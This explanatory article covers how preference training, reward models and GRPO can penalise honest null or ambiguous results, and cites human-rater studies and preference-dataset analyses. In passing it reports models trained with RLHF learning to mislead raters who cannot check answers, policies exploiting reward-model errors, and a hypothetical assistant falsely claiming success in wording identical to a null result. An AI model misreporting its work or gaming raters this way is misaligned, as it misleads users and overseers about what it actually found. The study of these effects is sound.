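# Training Language Models to Report Null and Ambiguous Results Without a Penalty from Preference Data

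## What null and ambiguous results are, and how preference training scores an answer

A null result is the outcome of a properly conducted test that detects no effect, or none of the size its designers were looking for. Scientists often get null results, and so do language models, the text-generating systems behind chat assistants, now that people use them to analyse data and run experiments. Developers influence how a model reports these results by training it on scores for its answers. Many of those scores come from people's judgments about which of two answers is better. If the judges, or the software that imitates them, score an honest null result below a confident finding, training will push the model towards reporting confident findings.

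Suppose a doctor gives an assistant the data from a drug trial and asks whether a new, higher dose lowers blood pressure more than the standard dose. The trial had 400 patients on each dose, and their readings had a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. Pressure fell by 0.4 mmHg more on the new dose, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) from −1.7 to +2.5. The doctor would switch if the new dose lowered pressure by 5 mmHg more than the standard dose. The right answer is that the trial found no detectable difference and that a useful one is very unlikely. An engineer can get the same kind of result when testing whether a new setting for the optimiser, which adjusts a neural network's weights during training, gives better models.

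### Five outputs that people confuse

| Output | What the assistant might write | Correct when | Evasion when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null result | "The trial found no difference, and it was large enough to find one that matters." | A sound test could have detected the effect and did not | The test was too weak to find anything |
| Ambiguous result | "These data fit a useful benefit, and they also fit no benefit." | The evidence leaves both answers open | The evidence settles the matter, or one more easy analysis would |
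| Failure disclosure | "I could not open the second group's file, so I made no comparison." | The attempt failed | The assistant barely tried |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | The assistant has neither data nor reliable knowledge | The answer is in the data the doctor supplied |
| Hedged answer | "The new dose is probably no better." | The wording matches the strength of the evidence | Nobody seriously doubts the fact |

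Whether a result is null or ambiguous depends on the test behind it, which may not be clear from the sentence reporting the result. If the trial had only 20 patients per dose and everything else stayed the same, the interval would run from about −9 to +10. The trial would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding a real benefit of 5 mmHg statistically significant, a probability called the test's power. "No significant difference" would still be true, but a report that gave only that sentence would present an ambiguous result as a null one.

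Failure disclosure is about the assistant's work, whereas a null result is about the drug. A judge who asks only whether the assistant succeeded can confuse the two, although a well-run analysis that finds no difference is a success. An assistant that never opened the second file might also write "the doses performed equally well". That would be a false claim of success worded exactly like an honest null result, so a scheme that rewarded null results by their wording would reward it too.

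Hedges vary in how much confidence they express. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to rate the assertiveness of a statement from 0 to 1, on a scale where "almost certain" ranks above "very good chance" and "probably not" above "unlikely". Such a scale measures only wording, which can be a poor guide to a model's internal certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.064 between the assertiveness of models' text and their internal certainty.

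A well-known example of an evasive hedge comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the unpredictable factors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its developers wrote that they suspected their instructions were partly responsible. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, so raters may have favoured hedged answers, and the scoring model may have learned to do the same. They did not test this explanation, but it is a useful warning that preference data can reward uncertainty too much as well as too little.

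### From a comparison to a score

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), Lambert (2025) breaks the basic RLHF pipeline into three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

The preferences come from raters who see a prompt with two or more responses and pick the better one. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the winner only has to beat the alternatives shown, so two wrong answers about the dose still produce a "chosen" one. Some rating scales allow a tie, but the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work did not, and its developers then reduced the grades to a winner and a loser. Without a tie option, a rater who finds a null report and a bolder report equally good must still choose one, and a slight preference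 for bold prose can decide the choice.

A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns these choices into numbers. It gives each answer a hidden strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the form that developers use:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

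Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. The formula can also convert a preference rate into a score difference. If raters pick the confident answer over the null report 60 times in 100, the confident answer's score should be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher.

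The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per response. For each recorded pair, developers compute the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) and adjust the model's weights to reduce the average loss. Suppose a rater chose the confident answer, but the reward model scored the null report 0.41 higher. The loss is 0.92. It would be 0.51 if the confident answer had scored 0.41 higher, so training lowers the null report's score relative to the confident answer's. Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no rater has seen.

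For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses per prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs to compare. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they hadn't been trained on with 69.6% accuracy. With that much disagreement, a consistent bias of a few percentage points against inconclusive answers would be easy to miss.

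As a description of real judgments, the Bradley-Terry formula is "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" (Lambert, *Lecture 2*). Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that it remains unclear why a model built for matching players in games should convert sparse comparisons of text into rewards. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 8* that a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's own psychology. This is the more pressing problem for null results, because a null report can be more honest than another answer but score lower because of its tone, and the score doesn't show why.

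Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, meaning the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. The aim is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early paper to use this penalty to keep a language model close to its original form. InstructGPT's developers used it to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, so it helps to preserve a starting model's habit of reporting null results but would equally help to preserve a habit of overclaiming.

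### Outcome rewards and group averages

Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the answer. The program compares the response with a reference answer, or runs tests on the model's code, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. Some setups give partial credit for passing some of the tests. Checking answers this way works well when the reference answer to the dose question is "no difference", because an honest null report scores 1. But if the question is about the 20-patient trial and the reference answer comes from a later, larger study, "These data cannot settle it" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a blind guess sometimes scores 1.

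A widely used algorithm for learning from such rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of responses to the same question, 64 in DeepSeek's case. Each response then receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

*OR Else* (2026) explains that responses scoring above the average get a positive advantage and those scoring below it get a negative one. Training makes the former more likely and the latter less likely. Suppose the policy writes eight responses about the 20-patient trial, scored with the pass-or-fail reward described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Two guess the reference answer, five guess wrong, and one correctly reports that the data are ambiguous.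 With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two lucky guesses an advantage of +1.73 each, and the five wrong guesses and the honest report −0.58 each.

GRPO assigns that −0.58 to every token (word or word fragment) of the response, so it penalises a careful analysis along with its last line. The honest report is penalised only when another response's guess matches the reference. If none had matched, all eight rewards would have equalled the average, and GRPO would not have favoured or penalised any response. GRPO also works with a reward model's graded scores. Dividing by the standard deviation can then give a slight preference within a group as much weight as a strong one, which is part of how optimisation enlarges small biases.

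Models are often trained on both preference scores and outcome rewards, as in the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Lambert describes some recipes from 2026 that train specialist models for separate domains, then have a single model learn from all of them. A specialist that had learned to guess on science questions could presumably pass that habit on to the single model.

### Where a penalty can enter

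The rater may prefer the confident report on the dose to the null one. This is the most obvious way for a penalty on null results to enter training, and it is detectable in the preference data.

A penalty can also come from whatever replaces the rater: a reward model, an AI judge (a language model prompted to grade responses), a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) or a pass-or-fail check. A reward model trained on few well-made null reports must extrapolate, perhaps from refusals and apologies, which use some of the same words. If it receives the doctor's question and the response but not the trial data, it cannot distinguish the 400-patient null from the 20-patient one. A rubric that awards points for "states which dose is better" penalises the null report even if every rater would have liked it.

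The third entry point is optimisation. GRPO makes a null report with a decent score less likely when most of its group scored higher, and over many updates a modest gap in scores can become a large change in behaviour.

Developers can check for each of these separately by showing raters matched pairs of reports for which the developers already know the correct answer, scoring the same pairs with the reward model or judge, and comparing the policy's reports before and after training. If the raters are fair but the reward model is biased, hiring better raters won't help much.

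### Disliking uncertainty and being unable to check

If raters do tend to vote against null reports, they may dislike uncertainty and mark it down even when they know it is warranted. Or they may not mind uncertainty but be unable to check the answer, and so take decisiveness as a sign of quality. The preference data look the same in both cases.

Preference data can penalize correct null reports even when no rater objects to null results, because most raters may be unable to check the answers. Suppose one rater in five checks the trial data and always picks the correct null report. The other four cannot check, and they pick a confident but false answer 70% of the time because it sounds more expert. The null report then wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it below the false answer.

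The clearest evidence that something like this happens comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and had crowdworkers mark errors in the results. They also annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves, as an estimate of the true rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive text. In the cautious text they reported more factual errors than in the models' ordinary output, while the researchers' own annotation found fewer. (The cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

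Other results from the same study are harder to explain. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues could not tell which caused which. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores more than any other fault, and far more than factual errors did. Raters agreed closely on what counted as a refusal (0.94 on a standard agreement measure, against 0.64 for factual errors), so difficulty in checking explains little of that penalty. Raters seem to have disliked refusals, which is fair if the model could have answered. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and they sounded cautious because the model was instructed to sound unfamiliar with the topic. None of them reported a null result backed by data, so the study supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large any penalty on null results would be.

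Preference training can teach a model to win approval from raters who cannot check its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), RLHF raised human approval by 6.0% and 9.4% in two question-answering setups and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators also became more likely to accept wrong outputs as correct. Models optimised under a different reward misled people far less often when wrong, which suggests that flaws in the original training reward caused the problem.

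An experiment would separate the two explanations by telling raters what the trial data support and then asking them again which report is better. If raters still prefer the confident report, they dislike the less confident one, but if the preference disappears, it arose because they couldn't check the reports against the data.

If raters dislike null results, developers can change the instructions or the criteria so that a warranted one earns credit, at the risk of more hedging on questions that have clear answers. That does little when raters cannot check the answers, since they would be rewarding answers for sounding humble instead of authoritative. Those raters need evidence, time and tools. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged the accuracy of individual sentences with online research and, in some conditions, an AI fact-checking assistant. They could also answer "Can't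 Confidently Assess", although the researchers asked them to try to avoid it.

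## How people rate uncertain answers and null findings

*The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that people mark down null results. In this experiment, economists judged descriptions of research studies, each randomly assigned either a null or a significant result. Publication records are weaker evidence, because studies with significant results may also be more precise on average, and researchers may never submit their null results.

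The researchers invited 14,087 economists at 200 leading institutions, and 480 (3.4%) completed the survey. About a quarter were PhD students, 7.2% edited a journal and 12.7% were associate editors.

### The same study with two results

One description covered a trial in Texas in which investigators offered $8,000 in aid to half of 1,188 disadvantaged high-school graduates, then counted how many completed a bachelor's degree. The completion rate without aid was 17%. Aid raised it by 6.6 percentage points in one version of the description and by 1.1 points in the other. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, was 2.9 points in both versions, so only the larger gain was statistically significant. Chopra and colleagues gave each economist four descriptions and also varied details such as the investigators' seniority, partly to hide what they were testing.

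In an experiment by Chopra and colleagues, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2024, economists estimated a study's chance of publication in a named journal. They gave the versions with null results a 14.1 percentage point lower chance (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.2), or roughly 43% instead of 57%.

The economists also rated the null versions lower themselves, so cynicism about editors may not fully explain their forecast about journals. On a scale from 0 to 100, their ratings of the null versions were 0.373 standard deviations lower for quality and 0.325 standard deviations lower for importance. They expected other researchers to rate the null versions even lower, by 0.46 and 0.417 standard deviations.

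These figures translate roughly into pairwise preferences. If the quality ratings of both versions follow bell curves with the same spread, a gap of 0.373 standard deviations means that a random rating of the significant version beats a random rating of the null version about 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to choices with that split would score the null version about 0.4 lower. The economists never compared the two versions side by side, so real choices could differ.

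The penalty was about as large among editors and highly cited researchers as among PhD students, and specialists in econometrics (the statistics of economic data) showed it too. Chopra and colleagues also found it when they looked only at the first description each person read, before anyone could have seen a pattern and guessed the survey's purpose. Economists are probably not unusual in this. Neuroskeptic describes an experiment on reviewers at a psychology conference in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* that also pointed to a preference for positive results.

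Chopra and colleagues found that the penalty for a null result grew when the result contradicted expert forecasts. They were testing the respectable argument that journals wanting to influence policy should favour results that change people's minds, which many null results don't. By that argument, a null result should do better when it contradicts the experts. They added expert forecasts to two-thirds of the descriptions, half predicting a large effect and half predicting almost none. A forecast of a large effect lowered a null result's chance of publication by a further 6.3 points (interval 1.1 to 11.4) compared with no forecast, while a forecast of almost no effect made no detectable difference. (The difference between the two kinds of forecast is less certain, with a p-value of 0.073, and neither the size nor the direction of any change in quality ratings is clear.) If users behave the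 same way, an assistant's null report will fare worst with the doctor who was most confident that the new dose would work, although that doctor has the most to learn from it.

The format of the statistics also mattered. Some economists saw the standard error and others saw a p-value, the probability of a result at least as far from zero if the treatment did nothing. The publication penalty was 3.7 points larger with p-values, though the interval, from −0.6 to 7.9, includes no difference. The result for quality was clearer, with p-values adding 34.4% of a standard deviation to the penalty (10.4 to 58.3). If the two groups were about the same size, that implies a quality penalty of around 20% of a standard deviation with standard errors and 55% with p-values. Reporting standard errors instead of p-values may therefore remove more than half of the quality penalty, but not all of it.

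### A mistake about precision

Chopra and colleagues then ran a smaller experiment on 95 PhD students and early-career researchers, who rated how precisely each study had estimated its main result. The two versions of a study had the same sample size and standard error, but participants rated the null versions 126.7% of a standard deviation less precise. This is the largest effect in the paper, and it is an error regardless of one's views on which studies deserve publication. In his summary of *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra (2023) suggests that researchers use simple rules of thumb to gauge precision.

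The participants had training in statistics and a short description in front of them, but they still seem to have treated "not significant" as meaning "not well measured". Neither a dislike of uncertainty nor an inability to check explains this error very well. Giving raters better information will not fix the problem if they reason from it this way.

Part of the penalty may be fair, though. In the Texas example, the 95% confidence interval around the 1.1-point gain runs from about −4.6 to +6.8, which includes the 5.7-point gain that the experts predicted in some versions and even the 6.6-point gain from the significant version. By the standard of the blood-pressure trial, where the data ruled out a useful benefit, this result is more ambiguous than null. The interval around 6.6 is just as wide, from 0.9 to 12.3, but it excludes zero, which is useful to an official deciding whether to fund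 the aid. An economist could therefore reasonably call the null version less important, but not less precise.

Each study had the same standard error in both versions, so the experiment can't show whether a precise null result would avoid the penalty. The comparison between precise and imprecise null results matters most for training, because it separates the 400-patient null report from the 20-patient one.

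### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Raters who take decisiveness as a sign of quality are following what psychologists call the confidence heuristic, the presumption that more confident people know more. This heuristic is sensible when confidence and knowledge go together, but it also rewards bluffing. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, review earlier studies in which people preferred overconfident advisers to advisers whose confidence matched their accuracy, at least when feedback about accuracy was scarce.

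Paid raters seem to apply the heuristic to text. Hosking and colleagues, whose crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive writing, give the rates for each style:

| Style the model was told to use | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones, whereas crowdworkers found errors less than a third as often in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones. The researchers' rates are rough because they checked only about 60 texts per style. They also excluded refusals, which made up 24% of the cautious responses and 3.5% of the ordinary ones.

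Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, argue that earlier experiments did not separate how sure the adviser seems from how much certainty the advice claims, so those experiments do not show that people want false certainty. Their 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, varied the two separately.

Participants had to forecast uncertain events, often the results of that day's sports games. Some advisers said "I am not sure, but" and then named a winner without giving odds, as in the Chicago Cubs example in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). Others confidently gave a probability or a range, saying that the Cubs had a 57 percent chance of winning or that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent,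 credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but they rated uncertain advice as highly as definite advice, or more highly. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. The exception was "probably", which lowered ratings when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

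A null result can be written in either style. An assistant could tell the doctor, "I'm not sure, but I don't think the new dose works any better," or it could write, "The difference was 0.4 mmHg, and the data fit anything from −1.7 to +2.5." If the sports results carry over, the first version will lose votes and the second may lose none, even though the second shows more of the trial's uncertainty. An honest answer such as "The new dose is probably no better" might be rated lower than its author would expect.

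Gaertig and Simmons later tested whether people act on uncertain advice as well as rate it favorably. Across 12 studies, 17,615 people made a forecast, saw the forecast of an adviser (usually a statistical model), and in most of the studies chose which one would determine their bonus. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. In all but one study, people given the range were at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Neither the width of the range nor the quality of the advice changed this.

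This may not apply fully to null results, for two reasons. First, people know that nobody can be certain about tonight's game, so a range sounds competent. But a question about whether a drug works sounds as if it has an answer, and a user may take a range as a sign that the assistant hasn't found it. Second, some people seem less likely than others to take confidence as a sign of expertise. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking judged moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, but this difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain.

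The other reason is that the uncertain advice still pointed to a particular answer. A 57 percent chance favours the Cubs, and a range of 30 to 60 points came with a best guess of 45. An honest report on the 20-patient trial can't offer a comparable recommendation. The doctor would learn that the data can't settle the question, and none of these advisers ever gave an answer like that.

### Ratings of chatbot answers

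For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 599 American crowdworkers and showed each of them answers to 18 general questions on topics such as health, law and biology. The researchers had prompted GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write both correct and false versions of the answers. For some participants, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals like "I'm unable to answer that question." All participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

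People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. Plain refusals averaged about 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale. Correct and false answers taken together scored nearly two points higher than refusals of all kinds, while correct answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than false ones.

Some refusals included a reason, which was either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The second reason is close to a very brief report of an ambiguous result. With two refusals in 18, including a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues found no difference between the effects of the two reasons.

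Nahar and colleagues point out that RLHF could teach a model to guess, because a user who suspects that an answer is wrong may still prefer it to no answer. Their participants did rate false answers as less accurate than true ones, but the averages imply that false answers still scored roughly mid-scale, at about 3.1 out of 5 against 3.9 for true ones. Many participants may have thought they were choosing a possible answer over none, rather than knowingly preferring a falsehood. The questions also had well-established answers, so a refusal left the user without available information, which an honest report of an unsettled question doesn't do.

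When participants rated the whole system at the end, those who had seen refusals gave it about the same score as those who had seen none, although people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the system that never refused. Most preference data come from comparing single responses, where the penalty for refusing was clear. Ratings of longer sessions might show a much smaller penalty.

Hedging lowers ratings less when the response still gives an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. Most also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which could be a label, a percentage or a sentence advising them to double-check.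 Signs of low confidence reduced perceived accuracy from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale.

That is a small drop, but being wrong lowered an answer's rating by almost exactly the same amount, because people couldn't easily tell that one shouldn't water a snake plant every day. Signs of low confidence lowered the ratings of both correct and incorrect answers, with no detectable difference between the two. In preference data, a correct but tentative answer could therefore look much like a confident error.

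Hedges had a much larger effect in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). In that experiment, 210 people read exchanges from a puzzle game in which one partner told the other which piece to place, then judged whether the move was right. Hedged messages lowered perceived correctness from 77.6 to 56.1 out of 100, and the share of wrong moves that people accepted from 78.3% to 36.4%. Players in the original puzzles placed 36% of the pieces correctly, so the lower ratings were closer to the truth. Letting people see the board lowered perceived correctness to 53.7, about as far as hedging did.

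A hedged answer sometimes deserves a lower rating. If the answer is less likely to be right, a rater should think less of it, and the hedge has helped the rater see that. The lower rating is an unfair penalty when a hedged answer loses to an unhedged one that is no more likely to be right, or when it loses credit for being honest about weak evidence. Researchers can't separate these cases from average ratings unless they know what the evidence supported.

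The distinction between adviser and advice seems to matter for chatbots as well. In an experiment with AI search answers, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that when the system hedged in the first person, people had less confidence in what it told them but answered more accurately themselves (summarised in *Why Bother Me Again?*, 2026). Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than impersonal ones such as "there is an uncertainty, but". This is a problem for anyone training an assistant, because the wording that best protects users from mistakes may also lower its ratings the most.

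### When judges know more

Wording has less effect once people learn whether an answer was right. After participants gave their first ratings, Warren and colleagues told them whether the chatbot had been correct. The kind of confidence or source display they had seen then no longer made a detectable difference, while the gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew to almost two standard deviations. On average, trust fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence sign than among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer cautious indicators, but some of the extra fall may simply reflect the higher trust that high confidence had produced at first.

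The researchers could look up the correct answers to those questions. With a null result, somebody has to establish what the data support. Knowing the statistics is evidently not enough, because the economists had the effect size and a measure of its uncertainty and still marked down the null versions. It might help more to tell raters that the trial was large enough to find a useful difference. Chopra and colleagues didn't try that, but they recommend guidelines that explain to referees how informative null results can be, and reviewing studies before the results are known.

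The evidence that feedback helps is less consistent. The preference for overconfident advisers was clearest when people couldn't easily learn who had been right, which suggests that a track record would help. But in Gaertig and Simmons's forecasting studies, people responded to ranges in much the same way whether or not they could see how the adviser had done before. Without feedback, people don't seem to give a system credit for caution. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants didn't learn which answers were false as they went along, and they rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

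Whether numbers help depends on their form. A standard error did better than a p-value, and giving a range of likely scores did not count against an adviser. Yet in the chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues, a confidence percentage earned slightly lower initial trust than any other display. This may be partly because "30% confidence" describes the chatbot, whereas a range of −1.7 to +2.5 mmHg describes the drug. People also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, some took it to be the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its work.

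Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was right half the time. Participants saw either one uncertainty score for the whole response, a score for each step in its reasoning, or scores for individual words. A single score made people less confident in their own answers but didn't make them agree with the model more often. Scores for individual words did make them agree with it more often. Scores for each step led people to check less themselves, perhaps because the display looked like a check of the answer. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The experiment measured how people used the answers, not how they rated them, but it gives reason to doubt that showing just any uncertainty score is enough.

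### From economists and advice-takers to paid raters

Some of the economists' penalty for null results may not transfer to the people who produce preference data, because economists spend years learning what journals accept and raters without academic careers do not. The economists' mistake about precision is more likely to transfer. If people with graduate training confuse a null result with a poor measurement, raters with less training are unlikely to do better without help.

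People in the forecasting studies had money riding on the right answer, which raters usually don't. Hosking and colleagues paid their crowdworkers £0.30 to score the overall quality of a pair of responses and £0.60 to check a pair for errors. At the median rate of just over £13 an hour, workers spent less than a minute and a half per pair on quality and less than three minutes on errors, and some prompts contained a whole news article. The instructions for finding errors told raters to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the low error counts suggest that many didn't have time or didn't bother. To verify a null result, a rater would have to open the data and work out the power of the test, which takes longer than looking up a fact.

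The instructions given to raters matter too. Hosking and colleagues asked raters to imagine being the user and score how happy they would be with each response. This is similar to the satisfaction question on which refusals scored so poorly, and a user hoping for good news about a drug may not be happy with an accurate null report. Researchers could instead ask raters whether the conclusion matches the evidence, which even a disappointed user can judge fairly.

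The order of the questions also affects ratings. Some of Hosking and colleagues' raters marked specific errors before giving an overall score, and their scores tracked those errors more closely than the scores of raters who judged only quality. Asking raters first whether the data could have revealed a useful effect might likewise tie their scores for null results more closely to that answer. But a rater's general impression could colour that answer too. When Hosking and colleagues included responses written for a different prompt, raters marked them as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

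Side-by-side comparison, the usual format for preference data, could favour well-written null reports. People who had to choose between two advisers tended to choose the one who stated the uncertainty, and a rater who sees a precise range next to a bare claim may notice what the claim leaves out. Ambiguous results are likely to fare worse. Their nearest equivalents in these experiments are the refusals that cited conflicting information, which people rated below false answers.

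## What preference datasets contain about uncertain answers

Developers have published some of the datasets they use to train reward models, so researchers can check whether raters voted against uncertain answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) made an early check in *Relying on the Unreliable* and found a small bias against hedges but no preference for emphatic certainty.

### Hedges in chosen and rejected answers

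To find phrases to search for, Zhou and colleagues sent nine models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, a total of 125,244 multiple-choice queries. From the replies they compiled a list of 76 "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain", and 105 "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe". Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with a weakener.

They then searched four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The datasets included OpenAI's summary comparisons and HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers and Anthropic's early assistants.

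| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Strengthened and weakened wording were both more common in rejected texts. When the two texts in a pair differed in style, raters chose plain text 9% more often than strengthened text. They chose weakened text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than strengthened text.

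These figures rank plain text first, strengthened text second and weakened text last, but they don't fit a single set of Bradley-Terry scores. If plain text beats the other two by the same margin, the formula gives strengthened and weakened text equal scores, yet strengthened text won more often. The comparisons involve different prompts, so factors other than wording may account for part of the gaps.

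The reward model had a far stronger bias than the data. Zhou and colleagues had it score questions about capital cities paired with 30 common answer openings, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings expressing certainty 0.82, and openings expressing uncertainty −1.86. If these are Bradley-Terry scores, a plain opening would beat an uncertain one more than 99% of the time. Such short fragments are unlike most of the model's training data, so it may have extrapolated badly.

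The language models showed a similar pattern. Earlier versions of GPT-3 used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version OpenAI trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way. Zhou and colleagues attribute the change to RLHF, though they tested a different reward model from the ones OpenAI and Meta used.

### What people do with a hedge

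Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to these expressions. They showed 25 Americans 106 questions about obscure capitals, each with the start of an assistant's answer. Participants could rely on the assistant or look the answer up later. They relied on it 89% of the time after a strengthener, 86% after a plain opening and 10% after a weakener.

People treated a plain sentence as almost as certain as an emphatic one. This complicates the finding about raters, because a rater who prefers plain text to hedged text may still be choosing the answer that sounds more certain.

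New groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with feedback. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. The groups differed in how well Marvin's wording matched its accuracy:

| Marvin's wording in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in those rounds | Good decisions in the last 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Emphatic about five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
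| Hesitant about five right answers | 66% | 98% |

In the last 30 rounds, Marvin's wording was reliable for both groups. A third group, for whom it was reliable throughout, made good decisions 97% of the time. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove careless ones, which raises all these figures. Needless hedges harmed people's decisions more at first, but the harm from false certainty lasted. A rater who only compares two answers doesn't experience that later harm.

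Zhou and colleagues' word counts can miss null results. "The trial found no difference" contains no weakener, so their method would treat it as plain text. Their findings apply more directly to ambiguous results and hedged answers.

### Finding the differences between paired answers

A word-list search finds only the terms someone thought to include. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that finds recurring differences between responses without such a list.

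The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers representing its content, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any pair. With so few available, each feature tends to capture a common contrast, such as lists against paragraphs. The feature's sign shows which response has more of that quality.

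Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values on a feature and describes the contrast in a phrase. A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if the smaller model's judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values.

The last step is a regression that predicts the rater's choice:

P(rater chooses A) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

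Word count is included because raters often favour longer answers. Movva and colleagues convert β into the difference between A's win rate when A has more of a feature and A's win rate when B has more of it, at equal length. If a feature lowers the win rate by 14 points, the response with more of it wins about 43% of the time. A reward model that matched this would score that response about 0.28 lower than the other.

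The features leave a lot unexplained, particularly in HH-RLHF. They predicted choices in that dataset with a score of 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.79.

### Conflicting results

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. Five of them contain these features related to uncertainty:

| Dataset | Quality of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Pairs that differ on it |
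|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| PRISM, conversations about values and controversial topics | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
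| Reddit, comments ranked by votes | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
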